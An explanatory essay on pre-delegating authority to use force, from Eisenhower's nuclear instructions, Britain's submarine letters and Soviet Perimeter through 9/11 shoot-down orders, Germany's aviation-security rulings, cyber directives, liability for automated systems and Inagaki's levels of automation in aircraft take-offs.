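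In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that only the president should decide to launch. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of Eisenhower's advance authorization. Johnson did so on the understanding that it was "basically the same" as the original. McNamara attached one comment, which censors have removed.

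*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes meeting notes from that month, which show how easily officials could confuse succession with the military chain of command. Johnson's military aide wrote that if nobody could reach the president or vice president, the power was "in McNamara's hands". The country had no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line for the presidency.

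Later in 1964 Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the presidential election, spoke publicly about predelegation. Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

In October 1968 Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara, proposed three changes. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) record them:

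- Under the old orders, an attack on the United States led to a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. Under the new ones, commanders could respond against one of them, and could limit the response if the attack was small or accidental.
- Commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.
- They would receive two documents instead of one, the second of which summarised agreements with foreign governments.

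Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day.

Clifford's first point is hard to reconcile with the 1959 text, which allowed retaliation only against the enemy responsible. The war plan may explain the discrepancy. Its first version, from 1960, assigned targets throughout the Soviet bloc and China to one massive attack. Burr notes that later versions let the president spare individual countries, but apparently the instructions didn't tell commanders to do so if they had to act without him. An order to retaliate only against the country responsible would have little effect if the only prepared plan attacked all of them.

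The record after 1968 is thin, and no declassified document settles whether predelegation continued. Feaver and Geers cite a report that in 1976 the government planned to revoke some or all of the authority. But Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, concluded that predelegation continued at least through the late 1980s. In 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that elements of it still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

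### Letters in a submarine's safe

Wellerstein (2020) finds that one leader has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons in nearly every nuclear-armed state. Each state therefore has to plan for that leader's death. A state may also tighten or loosen control as a crisis develops. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, on nuclear command in smaller nuclear states, warns that some of these states can't risk having their forces become useless when they need them most.

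In Britain, each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four ballistic-missile submarines, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unread when the prime minister leaves office. The government has confirmed that the letters exist but has never published one. The historian Peter Hennessy learned from former officials that the prime minister's options included retaliating, not retaliating, joining an allied navy and leaving the choice to the submarine's commander. Hennessy also reported that one check on whether Britain still existed was whether BBC Radio 4 was broadcasting.

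The letters leave a subordinate much less to decide than Eisenhower's instructions did. Unless the prime minister has told the commander to use his own judgement, he has to establish only that the government is gone, and he can take his time. A submarine hidden in the ocean is in little danger of losing its missiles, so spending a day listening to the radio adds almost no risk. An American general in Europe might have had only minutes before an attack destroyed his weapons.

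Secrecy has a drawback here too, because a submarine commander who finds his letter ambiguous has nobody left to ask. Eisenhower, by contrast, could have his commanders briefed to check that they understood his instructions.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, nicknamed the Dead Hand, came into service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from testimony. Blair described it publicly in 1993, and Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet command systems, explained it to Blair and to the journalist David Hoffman.

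In their account, the leadership would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker would then check whether the system had permission to act, whether they had lost contact with the general staff, and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If all three conditions held, the crew would launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to any surviving missiles.

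Feaver and Geers cite the Soviet Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter, as an example of automatic retaliation. But Yarynich said that the crew took the last step and that the leadership had rejected a version without them. Other Soviet veterans described a more automatic system, and no published document settles which account is correct. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter was still on duty.

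Perimeter gave low-ranking officers a rule to apply, whereas Eisenhower had relied on the judgement of a few generals. Yarynich thought it made war less likely, because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. The system could restrain a leader in this way while remaining secret, but it couldn't deter an enemy who had never heard of it.

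### Soviet commanders in Cuba, 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent General Issa Pliyev to Cuba with over 40,000 troops. He had medium-range missiles that could hit American cities and about a hundred smaller nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. At a conference in Havana thirty years later, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the operation, said that Pliyev had been allowed to use short-range nuclear rockets against an American landing if he lost contact with Moscow. Gribkov later wrote that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had told Pliyev this in person.

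The documents show that in September 1962 the general staff drafted an order that would have given Pliyev this permission, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, didn't sign it. On 22 October, as the crisis became public, Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to resist an invasion with everything except his nuclear weapons. On 27 October he forbade any use of them without approval from Moscow.

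Both accounts could be true if Khrushchev gave advance permission aloud in the summer and Malinovsky withdrew it in October, once the danger became real. But a cable could not have prevented Pliyev's officers from firing, because the weapons were in Cuba and apparently had no locks that needed a code from Moscow.

Submarine captains were harder to reach. On 27 October American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. He said the captain calmed down after talking with other officers, including Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff. Other veterans doubt that the captain came so close to firing, and they disagree about what the navy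 had told captains they could do on their own. Nobody disputes that the submarine was out of touch with Moscow and that those on board felt under attack.

### Does predelegation make a first strike less likely?

The first argument for predelegation is that it gives an enemy less reason to kill the president. If only the president can order retaliation, one well-aimed strike might prevent it, but the strike achieves much less if several commanders can also give the order. Feaver and Geers add that predelegation costs almost nothing, whereas communications that could survive every possible attack would be prohibitively expensive. They also think predelegation works better than relying on succession, because after an attack on Washington the next lawful president might be a cabinet member who is out of contact and has never seen the war plans.

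Predelegation deters only enemies who suspect that it exists. President Johnson publicly denied it while it was in force. Officials in Moscow may not have believed him, since they could have read General Partridge's interview, but the denial can hardly have strengthened deterrence. Publishing the details would also be risky, because an enemy could then look for ways to defeat the arrangement.

In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) proposes instead that the United States build a command system that could survive an attack, give up the first use of nuclear weapons, and no longer launch on warning of an attack. Its leaders could then take their time deciding whether to retaliate, and no general would need to make that decision within minutes. The proposal depends on whether such a system can be built. Supporters of predelegation could reply that nobody will know how well it survives until an attack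 has happened.

The argument against predelegation is that it makes accidental or unauthorised use more likely. A commander who may act when all communication has failed must already have everything needed to give a valid order, including any codes. Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander could make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below. Locks can't prevent this, because predelegation only works if the commander can open them.

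Supporters reply that the commanders were few, senior and carefully instructed. As far as anyone knows, none ever misused the authority. But this proves little, because none ever lost contact with the president during an apparent attack. Feaver also warns that when superiors control subordinates too tightly for them to do their jobs, the subordinates invent work-arounds that their superiors may not know about. A written authorisation with limits may be safer than an informal understanding without any. LeMay seems to have believed he had such an understanding before the instructions existed.

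Deterrence also complicates the test for whether predelegation is worthwhile. A ship's gun is useful when it fires and stops a missile, but nearly all the benefit of nuclear retaliation comes beforehand, from the enemy's fear of it. Once the missiles have landed, retaliation would kill millions of people and might save nobody. A president could therefore sensibly want everyone to expect retaliation but not want it to happen after an attack. Britain's letters allow for this, because a prime minister can write "do not retaliate" without weakening the threat, as long as nobody finds out.

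### What is known today

The US president alone may order the use of nuclear weapons. *A Sobering Duty*, a November 2025 report by Elizabeth Kos and Rebecca Davis Gibbons for CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the procedure from public sources. The president would normally confer with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and others, but no law requires him to seek or follow their advice. He would confirm his identity with codes from a laminated card, and the order would go through the Pentagon's command centre to Strategic Command in Nebraska. If he became incapacitated, the vice president would inherit the authority under the 25th Amendment.

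It is not publicly known whether any commander still holds predelegated authority. Hayes (2026), in *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict*, discusses a 2017 email from the command about presidential succession and the release of nuclear weapons. According to the email, the authority to order their use rests on the laws that determine who may exercise the president's powers. That fits a system that relies on succession, but it doesn't rule out secret instructions to be used if nobody can find the successor.

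Public debate in the United States is now mostly about whether the president has too much control. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Some members of Congress want to restrict the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

Governments have begun to promise that machines won't make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States adopted this as policy in 2022, and Britain and France made similar commitments. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision. The following month Congress made it US policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.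 In late 2025 the UN General Assembly asked nuclear states to guarantee human control in their published policies, though the United States and Russia voted against the resolution.

Feaver told the Senate that a launch system without people had been possible for decades, and that every generation of American leaders had thought it extremely foolhardy. The promise in Lima therefore confirmed an existing practice, at least on the American side. It does not restrict predelegation, because a general acting on Eisenhower's instructions and a submarine commander acting on a dead prime minister's letter are both human. Even Perimeter would comply if Yarynich was right about the crew, although those officers would be applying a rule that their leaders had chosen years before.

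## May a president hand over the decision to use force, and who answers for it?

Eisenhower assumed that a president could let generals use force in his place. The US Constitution complicates this because it gives Congress the power to declare war and the president command of the armed forces. A president who authorises a subordinate in advance may therefore be handing over a decision that belongs to Congress. American naval officers faced this problem as early as 1798.

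### Two sets of orders to Richard Dale

In the spring of 1798 French privateers were seizing American merchant ships. Congress had paid for warships but hadn't declared war. The War Department's *Orders for Captain Richard Dale*, dated 22 May, sent Dale to patrol the coast between Virginia and Long Island. The orders explained that only Congress could declare war or make rules about captures. Since it had done neither, his operations had to be "partial, & limited". In American waters, which reached one marine league (about three nautical miles) from the shore, Dale could stop any armed ship that was attacking or chasing another vessel. On the high seas he could defend himself if attacked.

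The War Department also wanted Dale to be off the mouth of the Delaware on 12 June, if possible, to wait for further orders. This arrangement proved useful because his first orders were soon out of date. On 28 May Congress authorised the navy to capture French armed ships that had preyed on American trade near the coast.

In 1801 Dale took a squadron of three frigates and a schooner to the Mediterranean. Algiers, Tunis and Tripoli, known with Morocco as the Barbary states, captured merchant ships from countries that didn't pay them. Dale's orders of 20 May depended on which of these states had declared war by the time he reached Gibraltar. The U.S. Government Printing Office published the orders in *Naval Documents related to the United States Wars with the Barbary Powers* (1939).

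| Situation | What Dale was to do |
|---|---|
| All at peace | Visit Algiers, Tunis and Tripoli with letters and presents, and start home on 15 October |
| At peace, but with signs of danger | Stay until 1 December, ready to "chastise" any state that declared war or attacked |
| Algiers alone at war | Blockade the port and sink, burn or destroy its ships |
| Tripoli at war | Blockade the port |
| Tunis at war, alone or with Tripoli | Patrol between Sicily and the Tunisian coast and "chastise them in like manner" |
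| All at war | Divide the squadron as he judged best, protect American trade, and sink, burn or destroy enemy ships |

The orders gave no instructions for what to do if Algiers and only one of the others had declared war. Dale also received a copy for Captain Samuel Barron, who could lead the rest of the squadron if Dale's ship had an accident.

The orders also set no standard of proof, and Dale needed one almost at once. On 1 July he found Tripoli's admiral at anchor in Gibraltar with two warships. The admiral said there was no war, but letters from the American consuls suggested that there was. Tripoli had in fact declared war in mid-May. Jennette (1985) points out in *Consuls and Commodores* that this was a few days before the navy wrote Dale's orders, though Washington didn't know it. Dale believed the consuls and left Barron to wait for the admiral to sail and then capture him. He told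 Barron that "being on the spot you will be better able to judge".

Dale asked again at Algiers and Tunis, and by the end of July he had a letter from Tripoli's ruler defending the declaration of war. Commodore Jones had weaker evidence at Monterey 41 years later, only a forecast of war and some old newspapers.

### Jefferson's account and Hamilton's reply

On 1 August the schooner Enterprise, on her way to Malta for water, met a Tripolitan warship and captured her after a three-hour fight. About 50 of the enemy's 80 men were killed or wounded, and no American was hurt. Lieutenant Andrew Sterett had the captured ship's guns thrown overboard and her masts cut down, then let her go.

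President Thomas Jefferson gave a constitutional reason for this in his *Annual Message to Congress (1801)*. He wrote that the navy had no authority "to go beyond the line of defense" without the approval of Congress, so it had freed the ship once she could do no more harm. He invited Congress to authorise offensive measures too.

The orders don't support this account. In a letter of 30 July, also in the U.S. Government Printing Office collection, Dale told Sterett to disable any corsair he beat on the way to Malta, but to bring in any he met on the way back if he could do so safely. The difference was presumably practical, since the squadron needed water. The orders of 20 May had also let Dale destroy an enemy's ships wherever he found them, which is hard to describe as defence. The modern editor of Jefferson's message concludes that Jefferson misled Congress.

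Alexander Hamilton, in *The Examination, no. 1*, replied on 17 December that Jefferson had more power than he admitted. Only Congress could take the country from peace to war, but if another state declared war, the two countries were already at war, so Congress had nothing left to decide. Hamilton ridiculed the idea that the navy could kill enemy sailors but not take them prisoner. He imagined a foreign fleet seizing Rhode Island while Congress was in recess. On Jefferson's theory, American ships could beat the invaders but would then have to release them, free to rearm.

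The dispute matters for any conditional order. If Hamilton was right, an enemy's declaration of war can serve as the trigger, because it also gives the president the power he is delegating. Jefferson's orders to Dale followed this theory more closely than his own, under which a president can delegate only defence and Dale would have had to write home before hunting down any corsair.

In February 1802 Congress authorised the navy to capture Tripolitan ships, which ended the immediate problem but left the principle open. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 was meant to settle it. It recognises that the president may send troops into hostilities without asking Congress first if the United States or its forces are attacked. He must report to Congress within 48 hours. Unless Congress approves, he must withdraw the troops after 60 days, or 90 if they need the time to leave safely. Presidents of both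 parties have disputed these limits.

### A captain pays for his orders

In Little v. Barreme (1804), the Supreme Court considered the case of a captain who obeyed an order that his superiors had no right to give. During the hostilities with France, Congress had banned American trade with French territory. The act let the president tell captains to seize American ships sailing *to* a French port. The Secretary of the Navy sent the captains a copy, with a letter telling them to catch American ships "bound to or from French ports", even if they carried Danish papers. On 2 December 1799 Captain George Little of the frigate Boston seized the Flying Fish, which was sailing *from* a port in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) to the Danish island of St Thomas. The ship turned out to be Danish, and its owner claimed damages.

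In *Little v. Barreme*, Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that the navy's version would have made the ban work much better, since a captain could easily evade a rule that covered only one direction. He had at first thought that orders should protect an officer from damages, because armed forces depend on obedience, but the other justices changed his mind. He concluded that orders "cannot change the nature of the transaction" or legalize a seizure that would have been a plain trespass without them. Little's suspicion that the ship was American didn't help him either, because the act gave him no right to seize an American ship on that voyage.

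A subordinate with an advance authorisation has to judge whether its condition has been met. After this case, he also had to judge whether his superior had the right to issue it. Captain Little could have spotted the discrepancy, since he had received both texts. But he would then have had to choose between disobeying the Secretary of the Navy and risking a lawsuit, with nobody at hand to ask. A captain who fears financial ruin will let doubtful ships go, so making captains pay damages reduces wrongful seizures but increases wrongful failures to seize.

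Congress reimbursed Little in 1807. This was fair, because the shipowner got his money and the government paid for its own bad order. Modern American law gives officers more protection but leaves victims worse off. Since 1988, people harmed by a federal employee's official acts have generally had to sue the government instead of the employee. But the government has kept its immunity from claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime.

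Officers can still face a court martial, where obeying orders is a defence unless the officer knew the order was unlawful or any person of ordinary sense would have known. That defence would probably have protected Captain Little.

### What may a president delegate today?

The main statute on presidential delegation, section 301 of Title 3 of the US Code, dates from 1951. It allows the president to let the head of a department, or another official whose appointment needs Senate confirmation, perform functions that the law gives to the president (FindLaw, *General authorization to delegate functions; publication of delegations*). The delegation must be in writing and appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The president may attach conditions to the delegation, may revoke it at any time, and remains responsible for what the official does.

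The next section, 302, loosens these requirements. According to Justia's *Scope of delegation of functions* (2024), it excludes functions that another law forbids the president to delegate or assigns to a particular official. It also preserves any "existing or inherent right" of the president to delegate by other means. Eisenhower's nuclear instructions were secret and never appeared in the Federal Register, so they must have rested on such a right, presumably his power as commander in chief. No court has decided how far that power goes.

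The president's continuing responsibility is now mostly political. In Trump v. United States (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. The ruling gave no such immunity to the officers who carry out a president's orders.

Most advance authority to use force reaches commanders through standing rules of engagement. The published parts of the 2005 version give every unit commander the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Hostile intent means the threat of an imminent use of force, and under the rules "imminent" doesn't have to mean immediate. The commander doesn't need to consult Washington, but the response has to be necessary and proportionate. If time allows, the commander should first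 give the other side a chance to back down.

A higher authority can also declare a whole force hostile. Troops may then attack its members without waiting for them to threaten anybody. They have to judge whether someone belongs to the force rather than what he intends, which is often easier, but this causes more harm if the declaration was a mistake.

Neither kind of rule fits an airliner full of passengers, whose pilot may be a hijacker or may simply have a broken radio.

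### The order of 11 September 2001

Before September 2001, only the president or the Secretary of Defense could order the military to shoot down a commercial aircraft. The 9/11 Commission found that planners had assumed a hijacked plane would come from abroad, leaving time to identify it and ask for permission to shoot it down.

At 8:37 on the morning of 11 September 2001, air traffic controllers in Boston skipped the official procedure and telephoned a centre in Rome, New York, run by NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The centre's commander asked his superior, Major General Larry Arnold, for permission to launch two fighters. Arnold remembered answering, "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later". He could safely launch them before getting approval because fighters can turn back. The first plane hit the World Trade Center nine minutes after the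 call, and the military had even less warning of the other three hijackings.

By ten o'clock President George W. Bush was in the air over Florida, and Vice President Dick Cheney was in a shelter under the White House. The line between them kept failing. The table is based on the commission's reconstruction.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | The shelter hears that a plane is approaching Washington. It is United 93, but the report relies on the plane's projected path |
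| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania after its passengers fight the hijackers |
| 10:07 | The air defence centre learns that hijackers had taken the plane |
| 10:10 | Controllers tell the fighter pilots over Washington "negative clearance to shoot" |
| 10:10 to 10:15 | An aide says the plane is 80 miles away. Cheney authorises fighters to engage it |
| 10:14 to 10:19 | A White House officer repeatedly passes the authorisation to the Pentagon's command centre |
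| 10:18 to 10:20 | Cheney telephones Bush, who confirms the order |
| 10:31 | Arnold's staff send the order to the air defence centre by instant message |
| 10:39 | Cheney tells Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, wrongly, that the pilots have the order |

One witness said Cheney decided in about the time a batter takes to decide whether to swing. But the order then took between 16 and 21 minutes to reach the air defence centre. The commission estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington by 10:23, so the order arrived at least eight minutes after the plane would have.

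The authorization also changed as it was passed down. The White House officer told the Pentagon that fighters could engage a plane if they verified that it was hijacked. Arnold's message let them shoot at planes that didn't respond to instructions, which could include a plane that hadn't been hijacked but had a faulty radio. The officers at the centre didn't know how pilots would, or should, apply this, so they never passed it on. The pilots under NORAD's control were told only to identify each aircraft's type and tail number.

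Meanwhile, other fighters were taking off from Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, under different instructions. Their general had received those instructions from a Secret Service agent, who was relaying by telephone what a colleague in the White House attributed to Cheney. From 10:42 these pilots flew "weapons free", which meant the lead pilot could decide whether to shoot. Neither Bush nor Cheney knew about these fighters, and the commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters knew about them that morning.

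The officers' failure to pass on the order was wrongful inaction, since Bush and Cheney wanted the pilots to have it. But the officers had reason to fear that the pilots would shoot down the wrong aircraft. At about 10:30, people in the shelter heard a report of another hijacked plane five to ten miles away, and Cheney again gave the order to shoot at what turned out to be a medical helicopter.

Cheney's authority was uncertain too. Orders to use force normally run from the president to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commander, and the vice president is not in that chain. Bush and Cheney both said that Bush had approved the shoot-down in an earlier call. The commission found no record of that call, but its records of that morning were incomplete.

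### Two generals with authority

Within weeks, Bush delegated the authority to generals. The Independent's *USAF 'can shoot down hijacked planes'* reported that Arnold could now order a shoot-down over the 48 contiguous states as a "last resort", and that Lieutenant General Norton Schwartz had the same power for Alaska. According to CNN's *U.S. Military Authorized to Shoot Down Hijacked Commercial Planes* (2001), the generals could use this power if nobody could reach the president or he had no time to decide. A NORAD spokesman told the NZ Herald that they could do so only when "an attack was just seconds away". Rumsfeld refused to explain the procedures in detail because attackers might exploit them.

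The change removed the slow link between the White House and Arnold. It did not by itself fix the link between Arnold's staff and the pilots, where the order had stopped. That required pilots and controllers to know beforehand what a shoot-down order would look like and what to check before obeying it.

### Germany's court says no

Germany also prepared for such an attack, but in a public statute. In January 2003 an armed man in a stolen light aircraft circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed safely. The Aviation Security Act, which became law two years later, allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if somebody evidently meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. They first had to try warnings, diversion and warning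 shots. Only the defence minister, or the minister's deputy in the cabinet, could give the order.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the provision void. The court let six people challenge it because they often flew.

One of the court's reasons was that the constitution requires a decision by the whole federal government in an emergency that affects several federal states. The act let the defence minister decide, after consulting the interior minister, if the government couldn't meet in time. Lawmakers expected the minister to make most of these decisions, since a hijacked plane would rarely leave time for a cabinet meeting. The court reasoned that if there was never time for the procedure the constitution prescribed, the state couldn't take such measures under that procedure at all. It also held that the constitution didn't allow the armed forces to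 use military weapons in disaster relief.

The court's other reason would have applied even if the whole cabinet had voted. Shooting down the plane would kill passengers and crew who were themselves victims of the crime, and the court held that the state may not treat people as mere objects in this way, even to save others. This was true even if the passengers would probably die anyway, because human dignity doesn't depend on how long a person has left to live. The court was also concerned that officials would seldom know for certain what was happening on board, and that time pressure would push them to act too early. Its objection based on dignity did not apply to an aircraft that carried only the attackers, or nobody.

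In Germany, therefore, no one, however senior, can be authorised in advance to shoot down a plane full of passengers. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would give the order anyway if there were no other way to protect the public, and the head of the fighter crews' association advised pilots not to obey. A German pilot would have to decide in the air whether to risk prosecution for killing the passengers, whereas a pilot under the American arrangement can rely on an authorisation.

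In 2012 the court relaxed its limits on weapons, allowing the armed forces to use military weapons in catastrophic emergencies. It kept its limits on who decides, and in 2013 it struck down the defence minister's power to act alone in emergencies that affect several states.

Shooting down a drone puts no passengers at risk. After many drone sightings over German infrastructure, the government proposed amending the law in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025). The draft would let the armed forces use weapons against a drone to prevent an especially serious accident. In an emergency within a single state, the decision would pass from the defence minister personally to the ministry, so that officials there could delegate it further. The ministry would have to inform the interior ministry promptly but would no longer need to reach an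 understanding with it.

Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026) reports that parliament passed the bill on 26 February 2026 with votes from the governing parties and the far-right AfD. *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik* (Stemmler, 2026) reports that the upper house approved it on 6 March. Germany has thus moved authority to a lower level in cases where a mistake would usually destroy only a machine, though falling debris could still hurt people on the ground.

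### Cyber operations

A secret directive that Barack Obama signed in 2012, and Edward Snowden leaked the next year, required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths or serious damage to relations with other countries. In an emergency, if there was no time to ask, the Secretary of Defense could act against an imminent threat or an attack in progress, provided that ordinary network defence wouldn't be enough and that the action was limited and not meant to kill. He then had to report it as soon as possible.

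In 2018, Donald Trump replaced this directive with another secret one, NSPM-13. According to Pentagon officials, it gives the Secretary of Defense defined powers to carry out time-sensitive cyber operations without asking for approval each time. On the day of that year's congressional elections, US Cyber Command cut the internet connection of a Russian company that spread political propaganda online.

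Speed was only part of the reason for the change. Under the old procedure, an operation could wait for months while other departments raised objections. Delegation shortens that wait partly because fewer people are consulted, but the objections were sometimes valid. For example, the military may want to disable a server that an intelligence agency is secretly monitoring, or one in an allied country.

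Congress passed an advance authorisation of its own in August 2018. If the president or the defence secretary determines that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting "an active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" on the United States in cyberspace, the military may take proportionate action in foreign networks to stop it. Congress has therefore settled in advance, for attacks of this kind by these four countries, the question that divided Jefferson and Hamilton. Another law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations.

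The Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13 in 2022 and reportedly kept most of it. As far as is publicly known, it still governs military cyber operations in 2026. Its text remains secret, so outsiders can't tell how far down the chain of command the Secretary of Defense may delegate the authority, or whether software may exercise any of that authority without a person's approval.

### Who answers for a machine?

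Courts can't fine or imprison a machine, so they have to look for a person or an organisation behind it. In war, the duty to obey the law falls on people and states. The governments that discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations agreed in 2019 that people can't transfer their accountability to machines. US policy on such weapons likewise makes those who authorise or operate them responsible for using them lawfully.

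Responsibility is clear enough if a commander switches on a weapon where it is bound to hit civilians, but harder to assign if a well-tested weapon does something nobody expected. Criminal law usually requires that a person intended the harm, or at least ignored an obvious risk, and in the second case perhaps nobody did. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. The gap concerns punishment more than compensation, because a state can be liable for what its forces do even if no individual is guilty.

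Using a machine also removes a safeguard that Marshall relied on, which is that a subordinate can refuse an unlawful order. Captain Little had both the statute and the secretary's letter, and could have refused to carry out the part of the letter that went beyond the statute. The German pilots could have refused too. A gun or a program will carry out an unlawful instruction unless somebody has built the legal limit into it. Whoever writes the authorisation therefore has to do the checking that a human subordinate might have done later.

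Civilian law has begun to assign liability for mistakes made by automated systems. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt the difference in fare.

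Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 goes further by assigning responsibility in advance. A company must answer for how each approved self-driving car drives, and the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while the car is in control. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in 2027. In the European Union, new product liability rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. Courts may also presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove one.

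None of these civilian rules would help someone injured by a foreign army's weapon in wartime. That person would usually depend on the army's government to admit the mistake and offer compensation.

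## When should a machine act because a person would be too slow?

Pilots and drivers often have only seconds to respond to a failure, and for decades engineers have given machines authority to respond for them. Civil aviation offers the best evidence on how this works because its accident investigators publish detailed reports, which armed forces often don't do.

### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives a simplified version.

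| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing. The person does everything |
| 2 to 4 | Suggests all the options (2), a few of them (3) or just one (4) |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 and 9 | Acts, then informs the person only if asked (8) or if the computer selects to (9) |
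| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

At level 5, the computer acts only if a person approves, so it does nothing if the pilot faints. At level 6, it acts unless the person stops it within a fixed period, called the veto window, so it would still act if the pilot fainted. But a two-second emergency may not leave time for a usable veto window. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, and two colleagues therefore proposed a level 6.5, at which the computer announces what it is about to do and then does it without allowing a veto. The announcement is meant to keep the action from surprising the person.

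Many aviation engineers have held that a person must always have the final say, which rules out level 6 and above. William Rouse, an early researcher in this field, objected that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it. Someone with time to instruct and supervise a computer could probably do the job alone. Inagaki cites an experiment in which tired participants were less likely to switch on the automation even when they were supposed to.

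In another study, Inagaki and two colleagues simulated the emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator at level 5, where the machine asks for approval at each step, and at levels 6 and 7. The procedure took the least time on average at level 6, and the operator's workload was lowest at level 7.

### An engine failure during take-off

Inagaki's best-known analysis concerns an airliner that gets an engine-failure alarm as it accelerates down the runway. The pilot must either stop or take off on the remaining power. The choice depends on V1, a speed calculated before each take-off. To stop before the end of the runway, the pilot must start braking by V1. Above V1, the aircraft can climb away with a failed engine, so the pilot should continue.

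The rule is simple, but near V1 the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alarm, work out what has happened, decide and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel much like an engine failure. According to Inagaki's chapter in the conference volume *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (edited by Scerbo and Mouloua, 1998), pilots at the time rejected about one take-off in 3,000, and about one in 1,000 of those rejected take-offs ended in an overrun. In 58% of the overruns, the pilot had rejected the take-off above V1.

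Inagaki's model starts when the alarm sounds. It includes the chance that the alarm is true, the chance that the pilot judges it correctly, the pilot's delay in responding, and the loss from each outcome. A pilot who can't tell whether the alarm is true may trust it or distrust it. Inagaki compares the average loss for each kind of pilot with the loss if a computer decides.

To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose we rate how bad each outcome is, giving 0 to a normal take-off, 2 to a stop within the runway, 4 to a take-off with a failed engine, and 100 to a stop that begins too late. Suppose also that 80% of alarms are true. Far below V1, the pilot has time to recognise half of the false alarms and stops for all other alarms. Near V1, the pilot reacts too late to stop safely, and continues 95% of the time and brakes the other 5%.

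| Speed when the alarm sounds | What the computer does | Average cost if the computer decides | Average cost if the pilot decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Stops | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Slightly below V1, where only the computer can still stop in time | Stops | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Almost at V1, where neither can stop in time | Continues | 3.2 | 8.0 |

The first and last rows agree with what Inagaki proved in general. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, but the computer does better when it is almost at V1, because a pilot may not realise it is already too late to stop. In that case the computer only ever continues the take-off. Inagaki thought no pilot would accept a machine that braked while the pilot was trying to fly.

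In the middle row, either the pilot or the computer could be better. If only 40% of alarms were true and the pilot never braked too late, the pilot's average loss would be 1.6, less than the computer's 2. So neither should have authority for the whole take-off.

A better display would remove some of the computer's advantage. Pilots have to interpret the message "Engine failure", which means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it. If the screen showed "Go" or "Abort", and pilots always obeyed it, their figure in the last row would fall to 3.2, the same as the computer's. But when Inagaki and two colleagues tested this, a better display alone didn't make decisions as accurate as transferring authority did. Pilots still make the decision on airliners.

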